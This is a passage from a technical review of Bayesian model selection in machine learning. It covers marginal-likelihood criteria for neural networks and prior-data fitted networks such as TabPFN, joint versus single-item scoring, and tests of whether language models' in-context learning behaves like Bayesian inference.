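In the most direct test of the earlier recommendation, Lotfi and colleagues repeated the experiment of Immer and colleagues. They trained 25 networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Some were convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and others were residual networks, which add connections that skip layers. They then compared the networks' ranking by approximate marginal likelihood with their ranking by accuracy on test images.

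With a prior precision of 100, the networks' rankings by marginal likelihood and by accuracy were positively correlated on CIFAR-100. As the precision fell towards 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, so choosing by marginal likelihood would have tended to favour the less accurate networks. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The precision had little effect on the networks' accuracy.

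The formula for the Laplace approximation helps to explain the reversal. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces a network's score by about 2.3 nats for every weight that the data determine well. If one network has 10,000 more such weights than another, its score falls by 23,000 nats relative to the other's. Improving its forecast of each of 50,000 training images by 0.1 nats would raise its score by only 5,000 nats.

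When the researchers tuned a single precision for all the weights, the correlation became positive overall but remained negative among the convolutional networks. Tuning a separate precision for each layer gave a better correlation, as MacKay had also found. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the theory gives no reason to stop there. The correlation can be negative with too few tuned hyperparameters, and the marginal likelihood will overfit with too many, such as a prior mean and variance for every weight.

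Some of the problem comes from the Laplace approximation rather than from the marginal likelihood. The approximation describes the posterior around one set of weights, although a network usually has many separate sets that fit well. If we widen the prior to include more of them, the true marginal likelihood may barely change while the approximation falls. But in the curve-fitting example, the marginal likelihood was calculated exactly and still favoured the worse forecaster, so a better approximation would not remove the whole problem.

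### Dropping the early forecasts

Lotfi and colleagues propose scoring only the later forecasts in the chain rule. Their *conditional marginal likelihood* is

$$\log p(x_m,\dots,x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{m-1})=\sum_{i=m}^n\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Fong and Holmes recommended this score, which is computed after preparatory training. Lotfi and colleagues instead use it to predict generalisation, and they were the first to choose and tune neural networks with it.

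In the image experiments, the conditional version was positively correlated with test accuracy at both high and low prior precisions, on both data sets. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions, because they were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence after training improved the correlation.

The conditional version also did better in *deep kernel learning*, where a neural network transforms the inputs of a Gaussian process and training tunes all of the network's weights as hyperparameters. On standard regression problems with 100 to 700 training points, tuning with the conditional version gave more accurate predictions when data were scarce, and its advantage shrank as the training set grew. The next table shows two harder tests. In one, models trained on one collection of handwritten characters classified characters from another. In the other, they estimated which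 way unfamiliar people were facing.

| Task and model | Conditional version | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, cosine similarity (accuracy) | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Characters, normalised cosine similarity (accuracy) | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| Characters, linear (accuracy) | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Faces, radial basis function (squared error) | 0.066 | 0.12 |
| Faces, spectral (squared error) | 0.076 | 0.10 |

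The evidence for this improvement is weaker than Lotfi and colleagues suggest when they call it clear. The marginal likelihood did slightly better in one of the five comparisons, and none of the differences is much larger than its standard error.

The conditional version doesn't cure overfitting, since we can also tune a prior to suit the held-out points.

### Kirsch's objections

In *Bayesian Model Selection*, Kirsch (2023) emphasises that the conditional version is still a joint score, while test performance is usually pointwise. An example from the extended version of the paper by Lotfi and colleagues (2023) shows the difference. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two sets of weights. One assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the correct labels of two photographs, and the other assigns 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging gives each correct label a probability of 0.5, so scoring the photographs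 separately gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The joint probability is only 0.09, because each set of weights does badly on one photograph, but this doesn't matter to someone who classifies photographs one at a time.

The other objection is that learning curves can cross. A model with a poor prior but the right form can forecast worse at the start, and better at the end, than a model with a good prior but the wrong form. Kirsch argues that the conditional marginal likelihood and measures of training speed both average over part of the learning curve, so either can select the model that will generalise worse. He shows this with a simple binary regression.

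An example with 1,500 observations shows how much depends on the split. The first model has 100 parameters to learn, so its expected regret after $n$ observations is about $50/n$ nats. The second has none, but its forecasts always score 0.04 nats worse than the true distribution.

| What we score | Right form, poor prior: average loss above the best possible (nats) | Wrong form, good prior (nats) |
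|---|---|---|
| Half the data, jointly | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Half the data, pointwise | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| A fifth of the data, jointly | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| A fifth of the data, pointwise | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| The next observation after all 1,500 | 0.033 | 0.040 |

The model with the right form will forecast the next observation better, but the joint score favours the other model when we hold out half the data. This supports Kirsch's objection, but the pointwise score does even worse on the same split because it never updates the model on the held-out half. The failure therefore comes from holding out too much data, and joint scoring reduces it.

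Joint scores are also hard to compute for large networks, as Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) found. In the image experiments, Lotfi and colleagues averaged over 20 draws of the weights and held out 7,500 of the 50,000 training images. In a joint score on that many images, a draw that beats the others by 0.01 nats per image is ahead by 75 nats in total. That draw then gets practically all the weight in the average, so the score measures a single network instead of the average of all 20.

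The extended paper reports that an ordinary validation loss, the pointwise log loss on held-out images, tracked test accuracy about as well as the conditional version did, provided its forecasts were averaged over the posterior. The validation loss of a single fitted network was a worse guide, and at low prior precisions a lower loss went with lower test accuracy overall, perhaps because single networks are more overconfident. So averaging over the weights seems to have mattered more than scoring the images jointly.

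Lotfi and colleagues largely accept that their score resembles cross-validation. They say that they were not trying to invent something starkly different, and that the score's practical advantage is in tuning many hyperparameters by following its gradient. They also acknowledge that it can differ considerably from the validation likelihood when a network's confidence is poorly calibrated. The tuning advantage seems a fair defence for deep kernels, but it gives little reason to use the joint score to choose among a few already trained networks.

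### Where the marginal likelihood does well

The marginal likelihood has a better record at finding structure in data. Suppose measurements with many coordinates vary along only a few directions, apart from noise. Maximum likelihood always selects as many directions as we allow, because each one improves the fit. Minka showed in 2001 that the marginal likelihood identifies the correct number given enough data. Other researchers have used it to learn symmetries, such as whether rotating an image leaves its label unchanged. Wilson, in *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong*, describes these symmetries as constraints that the training loss may not select for.

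A small example shows why the training loss doesn't help. Suppose the correct label is "yes" for 300 of 500 photographs, and for 300 of another 500 that are mirror images of similar scenes. A symmetric model has one unknown share of yes answers for both groups, and a flexible model has a separate share for each. Both models estimate 60% for each group, so their training losses are equal. With uniform priors, the symmetric model's log marginal likelihood is 2.6 nats higher, or 5.2 nats higher if there are 100,000 photographs in each group. Its lead under leave-one-out cross-validation is about 1 nat at both sizes.

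These tasks resemble parametric estimation. The number of directions and the presence of a symmetry are facts about how the data arise, and we may want to know them even when a more flexible model would soon predict just as well. Knowing them can also help with prediction in new conditions. A network that has learned that rotation doesn't matter can classify photographs taken at angles absent from its training data, whereas one that only fits the training angles may fail.

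The marginal likelihood has a mixed record for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process has a *kernel*, which describes how strongly a curve's values at different points are related, and the kernel's *length-scale* sets how far that relation extends. *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE* (2025) calls the marginal likelihood a common criterion for choosing kernels, and Lotfi and colleagues say that it works much better than standard cross-validation. A Gaussian process has few hyperparameters to overfit, and its marginal likelihood can be computed exactly when the noise is normal. The marginal likelihood can still be biased in small samples. When Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data sets with a length-scale of 4, selecting by marginal likelihood gave length-scales that were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points. The conditional marginal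 likelihood made nearly the same error.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still choose hyperparameters and architectures by marginal likelihood, mainly to avoid setting data aside. The software package *laplax* (2025) describes it as an important tool for model selection. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) uses it to choose networks for individual patients. The method also averages over uncertainty in the prior and noise settings, which should reduce the overfitting from treating tuned values as certain.

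Pal and Rai (2026) show another problem in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, which is that the standard approximation gives different values to networks with identical forecasts. For positive inputs, a network with a single ReLU unit returns its input whether its incoming and outgoing weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. With 100 observations at an input of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1, the approximate log marginal likelihoods of these two networks differ by 51 nats. Tuning the prior precision separately gives 0.50 for the first network and 0.01 for the second, but still leaves a gap of 3.9 nats.

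The exact marginal likelihood doesn't have this problem, because it averages over all possible weights rather than depending on the ones training found. Pal and Rai fix the approximation by first rescaling every network to a standard form. They prove only that equivalent networks then get equal scores, but in their experiments the rescaling also improved the networks' uncertainty estimates.

Another popular approximation is the *evidence lower bound*. It is the average log-likelihood under a simplified posterior, minus that posterior's divergence from the prior, and it never exceeds the log marginal likelihood. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, used it to tune a network with more than a million weights on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The tuned network classified only 28.6% of test images correctly. With so many more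 weights than images, the divergence outweighed the average log-likelihood, and the posterior stayed close to the prior.

Harvey and colleagues then multiplied the log-likelihood by the number of weights divided by the number of images, which raised the accuracy to 87.3%. On a range of image and text tasks, this method matched the accuracy of a grid search and cut the time from more than 88 hours to under three. But this counts each image as if it had been observed more than a thousand times, so the new score is practical for prediction but no longer a useful estimate of how probable the data were under the prior.

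*Position* (2025) argues for calculating the marginal likelihood over the functions that a network can represent, instead of over its weights. It cites a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) that rises when researchers corrupt the training labels and correctly ranks three image data sets by difficulty. The bound also tracks how quickly error falls as training data increase. However, that rate depended mainly on the data set, so these successes don't show that the bound can pick the better of two architectures for the same data.

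Fortuin (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, doubts that any general measure of simplicity could do so, because a prior on one architecture's weights has no meaning for another's. The two marginal likelihoods can still be compared as probabilities of the same data. But each depends on a prior over weights that nobody has beliefs about, and that prior can have almost no effect on test accuracy, as with the 25 image classifiers.

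## What do models trained to predict the next item learn about parameters?

Researchers can avoid choosing a prior over a network's weights by simulating many data sets from a prior they can describe and training the network to predict missing items in them. The weights are then used only to compute predictions, and the parameters in the Bayesian model are the ones that generated the simulated data sets.

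### Training on simulated coins

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, call a network trained this way a *prior-data fitted network*. For coins with a uniform prior on the bias, the training works like this:

1. Draw a bias $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate several tosses of a coin with that bias.
3. Give the network some of the tosses and have it forecast the others, one at a time.
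4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the log loss on those held-out tosses.
5. Repeat with a new coin, a very large number of times.

The network never receives $\theta$, but its best forecast is still the posterior predictive probability. Among simulated coins that give seven heads in ten tosses, the next toss lands heads two thirds of the time, so a forecast of 2/3 has the lowest average log loss.

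The same argument works for any prior we can simulate from. Let $p_x$ be the exact posterior predictive after data $x$, $q_x$ the network's forecast, and $H(p_x)$ the average log loss of $p_x$ when it is correct. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q_x(\tilde y)\big]=\mathbb E_x\big[H(p_x)\big]+\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x,q_x)\big].$$

Training can change only the last term, which is zero when the network's forecasts match the posterior predictive. After training, the network can take ten tosses of a real coin and forecast the next one in a single pass, with no further fitting. But a low training loss guarantees good forecasts only on average over the prior. Data sets that the prior rarely produces contribute little to the loss, so the network can forecast badly from them even if its training loss is close to the minimum.

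Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes. With known settings, the exact answer can be computed, and the network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from it. With unknown settings there is no exact formula, so they compared the network with two standard approximations. It had a lower log loss than both, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. *Universal priors* (2026) also found a trained network very close to the exact Bayesian estimator in cases simple enough to compute. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), however, the match got worse as the number of dimensions and the number of components in the prior grew.

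The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which forecasts missing entries in one column of a table, such as whether each patient has a disease. The first version took tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The latest version takes a million rows and 6,000 columns, according to its technical report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). It ranks first on ScoringBench, which applies proper scoring rules to whole forecast distributions. On another benchmark, tuned ensembles of conventional networks still outperform it on large tables and on forecasts for later periods or new groups.

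For the first TabPFN, the developers simulated tables from random causal mechanisms and random neural networks. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that TabPFN's uncertainty depends on this choice of prior. For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed the prior to include more tables with many columns, more with many categories, and more with test rows from a different group than the training rows. This changed the prior in the ordinary Bayesian sense, although nobody wrote down a density.

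### The same loss tests the prior

If the network forecasts each toss in a sequence from the tosses before it, the sum of its losses is, by the chain rule, the log loss of a joint forecast for the whole sequence. That joint forecast is the prior predictive under whatever prior the network has learned. For ten tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases, the lowest possible average total is 5.85 nats. It would still be 5.00 nats if the network were given each coin's bias. The difference of 0.85 nats is the information that ten tosses are expected to give about the bias.

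Müller and colleagues train on data sets of a fixed total size, but vary how many items the network receives and how many it must predict. If every split is equally likely and we average the loss over the held-out items, Fong and Holmes's theorem implies that the training loss is the log loss of the prior predictive divided by the total number of items.

We can also train on real sequences without specifying a prior. A network trained on tosses of many coins from one mint will learn how bias varies from coin to coin. Ye and Namkoong (2024) point out in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that this amounts to choosing a prior by marginal likelihood, which statisticians call *empirical Bayes*.

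With thousands of data sets, a prior is a claim about how often each value of $\theta$ occurs, and the score is a fair test of it. An analyst can then no longer defend a vague prior such as $N(0,100^2)$ as only a convention, as they could with one data set. Suppose the means follow $N(0,1)$ from one data set to the next, and each data set has 100 measurements. A network that forecast as if the means followed $N(0,100^2)$ would lose about 4 nats per data set, most of it on the first measurement. If we trained it only to forecast the last measurement from the other 99, it would lose almost nothing, so training would hardly correct the prior.

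### Ten heads in a row

Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another has a uniform prior on its bias. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, so they get the same score whichever way it lands. But the first person gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1024, and the second gives it 1/11. If we score ten tosses jointly, then on average the second person scores 1.08 nats higher when biases are uniformly distributed, and the first scores 0.52 nats higher when the coin is fair.

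The difference would also appear in one-toss forecasts if both people updated between tosses. After one head, the second person's forecast rises to 2/3 while the first person's stays at 1/2. But researchers usually train a classifier once and score it on each test item separately, without updating it, so the test score doesn't measure this difference.

Knowing about the parameters, and not only the next item, can matter a great deal for decisions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, describe a choice between a fair coin and a coin equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Suppose we get a point for each head in ten tosses and can switch coins at any time. Always tossing the fair coin gives five points on average. Tossing the other coin first, then keeping it if it lands heads and switching if it lands tails, gives 7.25 on average. A forecaster who knows only that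 each coin has a 1/2 chance of heads on the next toss has no reason to prefer either one.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single decision. A website recommends two of four films to a visitor who is equally likely to be one of two types, and the goal is for the visitor to like at least one. The first type will almost certainly like the first film and dislike the second, while the second type will almost certainly like the second and dislike the first. The third film has a 73% chance of being liked by the first type and a 50% chance of being liked by the second, and these chances are reversed for the fourth film. The first two films are the better pair, because almost every visitor will like one of them. Choosing the films with the highest individual chances of being liked would instead select the last two, at 62% each against 50%,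 and 13.5% of visitors would dislike both.

Wen and colleagues also prove a connection between joint prediction and estimation. Suppose we compare an approximate posterior with the exact one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their joint forecasts of $\tau$ new items. Under regularity conditions, this divergence tends to the divergence between the two posteriors as $\tau$ grows. With enough items, a joint score therefore measures the accuracy of beliefs about everything that affects the data. Joint scoring also works when a direct comparison of posteriors fails. An approximation made of ten networks puts all its probability on ten points, so its divergence from a continuous posterior is infinite, but its joint forecasts of a few items can still be good.

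### Networks that tie on single forecasts

To see whether this matters in practice, Osband and colleagues generated classification problems from random neural networks, trained several kinds of model on each, and measured regret against a forecaster who knew the generating network. The table shows four of the seven methods. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. In the version with *prior functions*, each member also includes a fixed random function, which keeps the members' predictions from being too similar where data are scarce. Langevin sampling draws weights approximately from the posterior but requires far more computation.

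| Method | Regret on one label (nats) | Regret on ten labels jointly (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The ensemble with prior functions ties with the single network on single labels, but its regret is a quarter lower on ten labels. The ordinary ensemble, a popular way of representing uncertainty, is hardly better than the single network on either measure.

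The researchers then gave the models a task in which they repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions and learned from the rewards. They left out Langevin sampling because it required too much computation. Models with better joint scores earned more reward over 50,000 choices, but single-label scores did not correlate significantly with reward.

These were artificial problems, and the models had the same general form as the networks that generated the data, but the pattern held when Osband and colleagues changed the size and type of the generating networks. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) extends the test to inputs with many dimensions. Randomly chosen inputs of this kind are usually almost unrelated, so a joint score on them is nearly a sum of single scores. The paper's solution is to choose two inputs and repeat them within each test batch. With this change,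 results on the artificial problems correlated strongly with results on real data. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), most tuned methods were again statistically indistinguishable on single forecasts but not on joint ones, and the differences on joint forecasts again correlated with performance in decisions.

### Reading a parameter from a long continuation

A network that can predict the next item can also generate long continuations of the data. Computing a parameter from each continuation gives a distribution of values, which represents the uncertainty about that parameter under the network's predictions. Fong and colleagues call this distribution the martingale posterior.

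The next table applies this to the two people who disagreed about the coin. It gives the standard deviation of the share of heads across many continuations, before either person has seen any tosses.

| Tosses generated | Certain that the coin is fair | Uniform prior on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

With one toss the two are identical, but in a long continuation only uncertainty about the bias remains. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with normal data and finds that generating several steps also leads to better decisions.

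Ye and Namkoong tested the method on regression problems whose exact posterior is known. They trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on simulated sequences, used it to generate continuations of 200 points each, and fitted a regression to each continuation. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recovered and exact posteriors, in nats.

| Length of training sequences | One coefficient | Eight coefficients |
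|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 6.19 |
| 32 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.19 |

The network received no coefficients during training, but with long enough sequences it produced a good approximation to the posterior for all eight. The tests used only synthetic data.

TabPFN similarly gives a distribution for one patient's outcome, but not for the average outcome of similar patients or the slope of the line that best fits the population. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) uses the forecasts of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, to construct posteriors for the mean and quantiles of outcomes among similar patients, and proves that the procedure converges. *TabMGP* (2025) generates the continuations using only TabPFN's forecasts, and reports reliable uncertainty estimates on a large collection of synthetic and real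 data sets. But its posteriors depend on the simulated tables used to train TabPFN.

### When forecasts are inconsistent

For continuations to work this way, the expected forecast after one more generated item must equal the present forecast. A network can violate this condition even if it ignores the order of its data. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.9 after one head and 0.2 after one tail. Then heads followed by tails has probability 0.05, but tails followed by heads has probability 0.10. Generating one imaginary toss raises the network's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.55 on average, even though it adds no real data.

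Mittal and colleagues show that several specialised transformers have this weakness, although their designers had assumed that ignoring the order of past data was enough to avoid it. These designs also did worse than a standard transformer in synthetic tests. The weakness seems mild in prior-fitted networks. *Position* reports that their forecasts become slightly too narrow over the first few generated steps and then stay stable. *TabMGP* acknowledges that existing theory relies on strict conditions of this kind and calls for weaker, more realistic ones. Its good results are therefore partly unexplained.

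A tiny inconsistency in a model's forecasts can affect estimation much more than prediction. Suppose a forecaster has seen seven heads in ten tosses and updates correctly, except that every forecast of heads is 0.01 too high. If the true bias is about 0.7, this error raises the expected log loss by only about 0.00024 nats per toss. But when the forecaster generates a continuation, the extra heads become data for later forecasts. The expected share of heads rises by about 0.04 after 1,000 generated tosses and 0.11 after a million, and keeps rising. The error would be too small to detect in the log score on any reasonable test set, but the belief about the bias recovered from the generated tosses would be badly wrong.

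*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) makes a related distinction for language models. A model whose forecasts depend on the order of the examples cannot be computing an exact posterior predictive. Its total log loss can still be close to a Bayesian's if each of its forecasts is close to the Bayesian's. That supports using the model for prediction, but it doesn't justify inferring parameters from the model's continuations.

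### Tests on language models

In *in-context learning*, a language model forecasts from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Many researchers have proposed that this is approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. The company would repeat this many times to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the generated results drift, the conclusion depends on how many patients the model has generated.

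Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coin biases tested. Over 100 tosses, more models drifted out of that range. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also both failed a version written in words about symptoms and disease.

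Part of the problem is that errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. But we need longer continuations to separate uncertainty about $\theta$ from ordinary randomness. The models' uncertainty about the bias was also unreliable. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as data came in, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses.

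*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with a few answers drawn independently from the model reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones. Both models are small and much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, so the test is weak evidence about those.

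Llama's long-run shares could settle down without giving the right answers. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama answered 78% correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its long-run shares without any starting answers. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78% and the log loss was 0.88 nats, compared with 3.04 for direct answers, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 to 20 percentage points. Adding fine-tuning reduced the gap to 7 points.

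It is also unclear what parameter these continuations describe. If each generated answer stood for the true answer to the question, a consistent model would always repeat its first answer. If the answers keep varying, they show how often the model would give each one, which is a fact about the model. In the coin and drug-trial examples, the long-run share is a fact about the coin or the patients, and further data could show whether the model's predictions about it were right.
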